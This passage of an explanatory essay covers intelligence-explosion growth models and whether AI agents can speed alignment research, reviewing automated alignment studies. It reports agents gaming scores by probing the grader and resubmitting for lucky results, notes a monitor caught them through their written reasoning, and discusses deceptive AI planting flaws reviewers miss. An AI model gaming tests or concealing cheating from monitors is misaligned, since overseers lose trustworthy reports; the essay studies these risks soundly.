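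Their views differ partly because they imagine different systems. Soares was thinking about a large network that is hard for anyone, including the network itself, to redesign. Kosoy's second curve is for AI designed to be as good as possible at self-improvement, which would presumably require a much better theory than anyone has now. Her scenario is closer to the seed AI, but it allows for ordinary AI research to continue for years before the special design overtakes it.

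She has a separate reason to expect sudden progress. Through her theoretical work, she has come to believe that current AI lacks several properties of human thinking. If AI needs these properties, and they come from new ideas rather than larger versions of existing systems, progress will probably come in spurts. She also expects transformative AI later than either Christiano or Yudkowsky does, because nobody knows when those ideas will arrive. An intelligence explosion could therefore be further away and more abrupt than Christiano thinks. AI systems that already did much of the ordinary research might help find the missing ideas sooner, but only if they were good at theory as well as running experiments.

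Yudkowsky commented on Kosoy's review, objecting to her description of him as someone who thinks that people can solve alignment on paper. He doubted that either theory or experiments on weak, safe systems would be enough, and said that humanity should "back off and augment" its own intelligence before going further with AI. He didn't address what she had written about self-improvement.

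## A fully automated laboratory in a growth model

Christiano expected a takeoff of months or years partly because of growth models, which economists use to study how research effort turns into better technology. Tom Davidson built one for AI in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. It covered spending on chips, research into better chips and the gradual automation of research. Several papers since 2025 start from a simpler case, in which AI systems do all the research in a laboratory without waiting for people, and the number of chips stays fixed. Any acceleration then has to come from better software.

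### The equation

The economist Charles Jones published the basic model in 1995. For an AI laboratory it looks like this:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · L^λ

A is software efficiency, or how much work the laboratory's AI systems can do on a given set of chips. L is research labor, t is time and c is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would improve software twice as fast. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is usually below 1. At 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

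The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c · L^λ / A^β. If β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient, the same staff will produce half as much percentage growth as before.

A human staff grows by hiring, but in the automated laboratory, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Substituting A for L makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Every improvement therefore adds researchers and makes the next improvement harder. If λ is larger than β, the extra researchers more than offset the extra difficulty, and progress accelerates.

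The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When a human staff grows at a steady rate, software efficiency can grow steadily only if A^β rises as fast as L^λ, which means efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as the staff. Economists can therefore estimate r from human research, before AI does any of it.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, explains the same contest with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two AIs on the same chips. The two AIs need three months for the next doubling if it takes six papers, but only a month and a half if it takes three. Progress slows if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the last, and speeds up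 if it takes less than twice as many.

The table shows three cases with λ = 0.6 and a first doubling that takes six months. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| β | r | First five doublings (months) | Efficiency after two years | Formal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 6, 6.7, 7.4, 8.2, 9.1 | 11 times | none |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 6, 5.6, 5.2, 4.9, 4.5 | 23 times | about 90 months |
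| 0.3 | 2 | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2, 2.6 | 103 times | about 32 months |

At β = 0.5, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the last. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 6/(1 − 0.933), or about 90 months, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. At β = 0.3, each doubling takes 19 percent less time than the last, and the formula reaches that point after about 32 months.

At β = 0.75, progress slows but never stops, and software becomes 11 times as efficient in two years. In Yudkowsky's formula, by contrast, the improvements add up to a fixed total when k is below 1. In a faster example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. That might roughly match the current yearly improvement in AI from software, chips and spending combined, though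 this would be after AI could do all AI research.

### Limits before infinity

With infinite efficiency, a fixed set of chips could run infinitely many researchers. This is impossible because a chip can do only so many operations a second, and any useful thought takes some of them. So r must eventually fall, and it reaches zero when no amount of research can improve the software further.

How far away that point is matters a great deal. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) compared AI training with human learning. They put a person's lifetime of learning at about 10^24 operations, and assumed that training the first AI able to do all AI research would take about 10^28. Matching human learning efficiency would then be a 10,000-fold improvement. They thought software could go well beyond that, partly because human experts spend little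 of their lives studying their subject. They estimated the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 powers of ten, and acknowledged a fair amount of guesswork.

In their simulations, r drops by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. Applying this rule to the cases above, with the limit ten powers of ten (about 33 doublings) away, changes the results a lot. When r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance, when software is roughly 50 times as efficient. The fastest doubling takes a little under five months, so growth is not really explosive. When r starts at 2, progress accelerates for half the distance, and the fastest doublings take about three weeks. In month 32, when the original formula gives infinity, software is about 7,000 times as efficient as at the start.

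The formal limit is therefore a poor forecast of when anything will happen. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They mainly study a weaker condition they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labor, chips or other inputs from outside the loop. This acceleration may be temporary.

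### Estimates of r

The best data come from image recognition. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the efficiency of training these systems doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. It compared this with the growth in the number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th percentile of 2.4. Forethought also reports Epoch's estimates for computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), how much data reinforcement learning needs (1.6) and programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle (3.5).

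None of these estimates is quite the right input for the model. A headcount doesn't show whether the average researcher got better or worse. The image-recognition estimate covers the computing power needed to train a system, but the automated laboratory also benefits when systems take less computing power to run. Chips also became more plentiful throughout the period, so some of the gains that seem to come from researchers may have come from larger experiments. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was about 1 to 4 under past conditions, and 0.5 to 2 once the supply of chips stops growing.

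Davidson and Houlden began with Epoch's 1.4 and adjusted it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training run add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

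Some of the adjustments are large but rest on little evidence. The first doubles r by using a value of 2, chosen from between the 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. The fourth cuts r by nearly half because OpenAI had measured a doubling time of 16 months for image recognition where Epoch had measured nine. The final range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58 percent of the probability above 1, not far from even odds.

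The speed of an explosion also depends on how fast the laboratory is making progress when AI takes over. If the first doubling takes three months instead of six, every later date in the table comes twice as soon. Davidson and Houlden imagined replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their model, the extra copies speed up progress 2.8 times and the faster thinking speeds it up 5.5 times, or about 15 times together. Faster thinking helps more because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Interviews with AI researchers pointed to speed-ups of 10 or 28 times, depending on how the interviewer asked. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

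Their simulations gave about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress would require six years of software progress. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

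*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software gains that let AI do more research per chip from gains that let it do tasks only people could do before. Treating better software simply as more researchers ignores this difference. In the paper's model the tasks are complements, so the tasks that still need people can limit progress on the whole. A fully automated laboratory doesn't have this bottleneck, but until research is fully automated, r alone isn't enough to predict how quickly progress will accelerate.

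### Whether chips hold it up

The basic equation includes only the chips that run the AI researchers, but researchers also need chips for experiments. If a laboratory has a million times as many researchers but can run no more experiments than before, most of the researchers may have nothing useful to do.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this objection into the model. They replaced labor with research effort, F, which depends on both labor, L, and chips for experiments, K:

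F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on chips, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more labor can make up for too few chips. The table shows the effect with equal weights, a fixed supply of chips, and research effort starting at 1.

| Labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
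| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is 0.5, no amount of AI labor can more than double research effort. The number of researchers may keep growing, but each improvement is harder to find than the last and the laboratory can't increase its effort to match. Progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since progress would then accelerate even with a fixed human staff.

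When σ is above 1, λ again has to exceed β for progress to accelerate. When σ is exactly 1, labor counts only in proportion to its weight, so λ(1−γ) has to exceed β. With equal weights and λ = 0.6, λ(1−γ) is 0.3. The laboratory with β = 0.5, which had been accelerating, now slows down, and the one with β = 0.3 keeps doubling every six months.

Davidson and Houlden use the middle case, in which labor and chips each count for half, and include labor's weight in their definition of r. Under that definition, their median r of 1.2 requires a β of 0.25. Each doubling then takes only about 3 percent less time than the last, compared with 7 percent in the simple model with the same r. Two models with the same r can therefore give noticeably different dates.

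To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how laboratories responded as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. A company that could easily replace people with chips would have bought many more chips per employee, while one that needed both in fixed proportions would have changed the mix very little. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, chips would not prevent an explosion.

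Researchers may need experiments close to the size of the newest model, and these get more expensive as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, they got the opposite answer and estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in their growth model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

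The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that fraction to every company and year. As they point out, this makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, in which experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing and final training runs took 10 percent. The two figures may count different things. If the true fraction stayed the same throughout, using the wrong one would do no harm, but if it changed over the decade, both values of σ could be badly off.

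So the disagreement is mostly about whether researchers have to test ideas at full size. Forethought gives reasons to think they often don't. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labor could also find bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. More efficient training also reduces the computing power that every experiment needs.

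Whitfill and Wu answer the last point in their second version. If a laboratory uses each efficiency gain to train a more capable model, full-size experiments grow along with the model, and the laboratory can run no more of them than before. It could instead make the next model no larger and use the savings for experiments. It would give up some immediate capability, which it might accept if the model's main job was research.

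The history of AI algorithms adds to the case for a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Hans Gundlach and others that better algorithms for the main stage of training multiplied efficiency by 2.5 a year in the largest models but by only 1.5 a year in small ones. Some improvements therefore help only with more chips. In an extreme version of this bottleneck, capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where T is training computing power. Once A passes T, better algorithms do nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

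But laboratories had growing numbers of chips during those years, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that would use them. If the supply stopped growing, they would look for algorithms that made better use of the chips they had, as university researchers already do. The past record therefore probably makes the bottleneck look somewhat worse than it would be, though nobody has tested this by running a leading laboratory on a fixed supply of chips.

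Training time raises a similar problem, since the largest runs take months. Forethought replies that a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. With a 30-fold gain, it could make the next run a third as long and still train with ten times the effective computing power. If each run is shorter than the last, training time delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it.

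### How many researchers can work at once

All these versions keep λ constant. At λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and a billion times as many make it about 250,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no real organisation could go on gaining like this. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them and use the results to decide what to change next.

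Trammell adds to the model the technology for dividing up work and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. This technology limits how many researchers the laboratory can use at any time. If it improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual conclusion holds. If it improves more slowly, an explosion may come later or not at all.

Suppose that, in the three cases, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows only as the square root of software efficiency. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(0.3−β). With β = 0.5, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, instead of 7 percent less time. With β = 0.3, the dramatic case becomes a steady doubling every six months. An estimate of r above 1 would therefore not be enough to predict an explosion, although an estimate below 1 would still count against one.

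AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything earlier ones have learned. But copies also share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually. AI researchers could also become individually better, which would speed up research without increasing their number.

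Existing AI agents run into diminishing returns quickly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares them to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the rest to people. In one METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but got almost nothing more after spending a few thousand dollars on a run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 percent. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and a fully automated laboratory would by definition have agents that could find the harder improvements too. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the r of human researchers will carry over to AI labor.

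### The loop at its present strength

No laboratory is fully automated yet. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, with the existing mixture of people and AI, the loops are still too weak for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They multiply three numbers: the return to research, how much research effort more capable AI adds, and how much capability more efficient software adds. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

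They put the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have been tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort to keep the loop going, or about 15 percent more effort per point.

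The actual productivity gain per point looks lower than the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that report is accurate, the gain is about 9 percent per point. To meet the threshold, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points.

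The fourfold figure is a self-report that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high, and speeding up individual tasks raises total research output by less, because research also needs chips. Both suggest that the 9 percent is too high. But the 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. The return of 1 also comes from estimates made before coding agents became common. The calculation is decent evidence that the loop was too weak over that period as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about next year.

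An acceleration might also be confined to certain skills. AI can practise making algorithms faster, and can practise much of mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the results. It may improve much more slowly at work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would be quite close to the order of events that Christiano rejected, even though the AI systems would be doing ordinary research.

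The speedup in AI progress might not last long. If AI can improve only one of two equally expensive steps in a training run, the cost of the run can never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back.

### When the supply of chips grows

Holding the number of chips fixed makes the model simpler, but laboratories keep buying more. Better AI earns more revenue, the revenue buys chips, and the chips help to produce better AI. AI can also help to design better chips and, eventually, to build the factories that make them.

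Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself. It gives about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These estimates are based on judgement. The loops with better odds are also likely to be slower, because building a factory takes much longer than changing a program.

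The loops can reinforce one another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in several sectors, with higher output paying for more research. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI, they automated all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the model reached infinite growth within six years. They conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. This makes a low r for software less reassuring, since an explosion that stalls because the chip supply is fixed could restart when more chips arrive.

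Agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Halperin, Trammell, Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the paper with Cunningham, and Davidson co-wrote several of the others. The papers also rely on much of the same data from Epoch.

### What kind of explosion a workforce would produce

An automated laboratory needs chips to run its researchers, carry out their experiments and train their successors, so an explosion would probably start at a large company. In Yudkowsky's account, by contrast, a small group could set one off with one good design. Counting chips would not be enough to follow what was happening, because when r is above 1, software improves faster and faster while the number of chips stays the same. Forethought warns that rules based on the computing power used in training could quickly go out of date for this reason.

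Many AI researchers would contribute to the improvements. Davidson and Houlden describe a laboratory with 30,000 of them, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. After the equivalent of six years of progress, the laboratory might have 30 million far more capable AI researchers, thinking 120 times as fast as a human expert.

Even with many contributors, one laboratory can pull far ahead of the others. Suppose two laboratories follow the β = 0.3 curve and one starts three months earlier. After three months, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. That ratio grows to about 3 after two years and 22 after 30 months, if the model's limits are still far enough away. At β = 0.75, the same head start shrinks to a ratio of 1.3 after two years. The leader pulls away only when progress is accelerating and the other laboratory can't copy its discoveries.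 Hanson's objection that knowledge spreads therefore applies to an automated workforce as well as to a seed AI.

People would probably get more warning than in Yudkowsky's story, because they can estimate the speed-up from AI, the need for chips and r while humans still do part of the work. METR, where Cunningham and Whitfill work, studies recursive self-improvement to learn whether to expect faster growth in capabilities than in the past five years. Forethought proposes that companies measure their software progress, report it to trusted outsiders and agree not to exceed some pace, such as five times the recent one, without special precautions.

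The warning might be hard to interpret. After two years, software is 11 times as efficient if r is 0.8 and 23 times as efficient if r is 1.2. A laboratory that could measure efficiency only to within a factor of two might be unable to tell which path it was on. Much of what outsiders would need to know is also unpublished, including how laboratories divide their chips between experiments and AI researchers.

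An explosion driven by ordinary research could still bring years of progress in months if r is well above 1, the laboratory starts fast and it can run enough experiments.

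## Whether AI labor speeds alignment research as much as capabilities

Years of AI progress in a few months would be less dangerous if alignment research sped up as well. Whether that is possible depends partly on how AI improves itself. A laboratory whose AI systems do ordinary research can assign some of them to alignment while the improvement is still under way. It can't do this if a single system rewrites itself with no people involved.

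In the seventh disagreement of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argued that self-improvement wouldn't quickly push people into a lethal situation, because AI would speed up both alignment and capabilities research. He expected AI systems to help research in small ways fairly soon, by generating ideas, spotting problems with them and suggesting changes, well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could double it, he thought, they could also greatly speed up alignment research.

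He accepted that faster research doesn't remove the problem, because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AI systems would. But he thought aligned systems could also reduce the danger in other ways. In his fifth disagreement, he mentions convincing demonstrations of the risk from unaligned AI, and using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively.

### The premise of comparable gains

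The argument works only if alignment research gains about as much from AI labor as capabilities research does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human researchers would need ten years to build dangerously capable AI and eight years to learn how to align it.

| Capabilities speed-up | Alignment speed-up | Dangerous AI possible after | Alignment ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 10 years | 8 years |
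| 5 times | 5 times | 2 years | 1.6 years |
| 5 times | 3 times | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 5 times | 2 times | 2 years | 4 years |

Suppose that without AI labor, alignment research would take eight years and capabilities research ten. If AI makes capabilities research five times as fast, alignment research has to run at least four times as fast to be ready in time. If both run five times as fast, alignment research still finishes first, but its lead shrinks from two years to less than five months. Governments and company boards would have to act within those months, and AI may not make them any faster.

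The laboratory also chooses how to divide its AI labor. Christiano's claim is about what AI systems could do for alignment. Even if the systems were equally good at both kinds of research, alignment would fall behind if the laboratory assigned nearly all of them to capabilities.

### Work without a clear score

TekhneMakre, a commenter on Christiano's post, doubted that AI would speed up alignment research as much as capabilities research. AI speeds up work that has a clear measure of success, and alignment research often has none. A capabilities researcher can run a new model on a set of programming problems and count the correct answers. An alignment researcher may want to know whether a model would still behave well if it had a real chance to seize power. Nobody can safely give it that chance, so the researcher has to study something else and judge how much it reveals about what the model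 would do.

Mistakes in alignment research can also be harder to correct than mistakes in capabilities research. A laboratory that wastes six months on a poor training method can switch to another, but one that wrongly concludes a very powerful model is safe may not get a chance to correct the error.

In his first disagreement, Christiano thought researchers could learn a lot about alignment by trial and error, because they have small models that show alignment failures and standards for interpretability that nobody can yet meet. AI systems can work towards goals like these. But he added that researchers don't get clear feedback about which of their analogies are right. AI labor could therefore produce many results about small models without settling whether they apply to a dangerous one.

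People may also have to do a larger share of alignment research than of capabilities research. If they still do 10 percent of capabilities research and 30 percent of alignment research, the earlier formula, 1/(1 − f), gives a maximum speed-up of 10 times for capabilities and about 3.3 times for alignment. The 30 percent might include deciding what behavior is acceptable and whether the evidence is good enough to release a model. A laboratory could let AI make these decisions, but only if it already had good reason to trust the AI.

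Christiano originally also claimed, in the 22nd disagreement, that AI would make human alignment work obsolete. He withdrew that claim after Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned it. The withdrawal doesn't undermine the seventh disagreement, because AI can speed up a field without replacing the people in it. But if the remaining human work is slow, the speed-up may be much smaller than Christiano's argument requires.

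### Checking research and producing it

AI labor would help alignment a great deal if people could check its results quickly. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that they couldn't do this for the results that matter most. He reasoned that any AI plan powerful enough to save the world would have to use facts that people don't know, so people couldn't work out all its consequences and check it before using it.

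Christiano replied in his 19th disagreement that checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of research and development. When readers asked for examples, he said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. He also said that it is much easier to check that general relativity explains the observations than to invent the theory, and much easier to test a new chip than to build one.

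In the last two examples, though, the checker can compare the product with something outside it. A physicist has the observations, and an engineer can run the chip. Some alignment research can be checked this way. If an AI system invents a tool for reading a network's parameters, researchers can plant a known fact in a network and see whether the tool finds it. They have no such test for a claim that a training method will keep working on models far more capable than any they have.

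John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, gave counterexamples. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. He suspected that people believe checking is easy because they think of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as guessing a password. A laboratory could make checking easier by accepting only work that comes with a proof or a decisive test, but it would have to reject a lot of useful research, possibly including the research it needed most.

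Checking gets harder when the producer wants to deceive. The mathematician Alfred Kempe made an honest mistake in his 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it took eleven years for Percy Heawood to find it. A dishonest author could look for the kind of mistake that readers usually miss and put it where they were least likely to look. The checker would have to find every such flaw, because missing one is enough for the deception to succeed. Christiano's examples mostly concern honest colleagues, so they provide little evidence about a badly aligned AI that does alignment research.

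This problem can arise even if an AI system doesn't want to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents an argument rather than an experiment, and assumes that the AI agents are not secretly working against their developers. If developers train agents on human approval, training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

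The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research does, and that people's judgement on some of them is reliably poor. They point out that physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to give it up. Alignment researchers may have to be right before they have the experiments or theory to correct their mistakes.

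One of these fuzzy tasks is combining many results into a single judgement. Suppose a laboratory initially believes there is an even chance that its next model has a hidden aim. Ten studies then each produce a result that is twice as likely if the model has no hidden aim. If the studies are independent, the odds against a hidden aim become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of one falls to about 0.1 percent. But if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, together they may be worth little more than one study, which would leave the chance near one in three. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions.

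AI labor could therefore multiply the number of alignment papers without adding nearly as much reliable knowledge. The laboratory might not notice, because papers that share the same errors can look convincing as a group.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on related tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over, but they would need a way to tell whether it had. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it in front of a person. People would still have to decide some difficult parts and combine answers that depend on one another. Neither remedy is ready, but AI systems might help develop both.

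### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether models that contribute to their successors could help alignment researchers as much. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* on a problem with a numerical score. They had a small model teach a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The goal is for the larger model to learn to do the task well despite its teacher's many mistakes.

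The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student could reach 80 percent by training on correct answers, a score of 0.5 means the student reaches 70 percent. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and got 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

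The agents had far more working time and could invent new methods, so the scores don't measure how much better they are at research. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the best methods in a more realistic setting, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the improvement was no larger than random variation. They suspected they hadn't applied the method well enough.

Their experience gives some support to Christiano's view on checking, since they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with those ideas themselves. They expected checking to become harder if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents could then produce methods that work for reasons nobody understands.

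### Ten failures with public tests

The most direct evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Anthropic's blog has a version with a less cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior that public tests already measure:

| Failure | What the model does |
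|---|---|
| Sycophancy | gives up the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | obeys a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | follows instructions planted in data it is reading |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or secret steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support |
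| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | exploits a flawed measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix it in a small open model. Four other agents first surveyed the published research. Each of the five then proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could read about it on a shared forum. They repeated this for up to 48 hours.

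The score measures what fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closes. If a model starts at 0.40 and reaches 0.85, it has closed 0.45 of a gap of 0.60, or 75 percent. Each failure had three to five tests, and the program combined their scores with a geometric mean so that an agent couldn't do well by fixing only the easiest test. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and 10 percent on a third would score 43 percent, while an ordinary average would give it 63 percent.

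The monitor rejected methods that used test data or answers from a stronger model. The scoring program disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also improved on the original model in an extra test the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which an AI plays out conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. The models did better in these conversations on almost every failure, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

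These checks make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to pass the tests. They also show that the agents' progress depended heavily on good tests, since the improvement didn't carry over to other tests when the agents worked with only one. People had selected and validated the tests beforehand, and that work is a substantial part of the research.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

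Anthropic illustrates this with deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average and six researchers closed 20 percent. But the agents' figure uses the best of many attempts in each run, while the researchers' figure averages all six people's ideas. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of about 150 noisy scores makes the agents look better than they are, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The cost difference is clearer. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chips, while a researcher was paid $150.

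In another experiment, 30 runs began with a human idea and 30 began with an idea the agents chose. Both groups did about equally well. But every run began with a survey of published research, so the result doesn't show that the agents could have managed without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on one published technique. An alignment problem with little earlier research would be a harder test, and many of the most important problems may be like that.

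The agents sometimes cheated. In the earlier study by Wen and colleagues, some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks the agents found. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. An AI monitor caught these partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, which often described the cheating, so it would have less evidence against an agent that hid its cheating more carefully.

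### From small models to a successor

In an early trial closer to Christiano's hope, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples, and the best set closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, with its full training, reached 72 percent.

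This is encouraging, since a weaker model nearly matched the score of a much larger training effort. But Petri was used for both the score Sonnet 5 was working to raise and the final comparison, which covered only the same ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many other problems. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would last if developers later trained the model extensively on other tasks.

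*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. But all three projects came at least partly from Anthropic's fellowship program and share several researchers, so these studies don't amount to independent confirmation. The researchers have released their code, so outsiders can now try to repeat the work.

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may still improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try about 150 methods per failure because each training run took half an hour. Some dangerous behavior may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each attempt took three days, five agents would need 90 days for 150 attempts. Capabilities research has slow experiments too, but its researchers can usually get useful feedback sooner. Their suggestions include training AI to predict which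 experiments will succeed and finding short tests that reliably predict the results of long ones. Agents of this kind also need a score to improve, and some alignment failures have no test yet, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one.

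## AI research work at Anthropic and OpenAI

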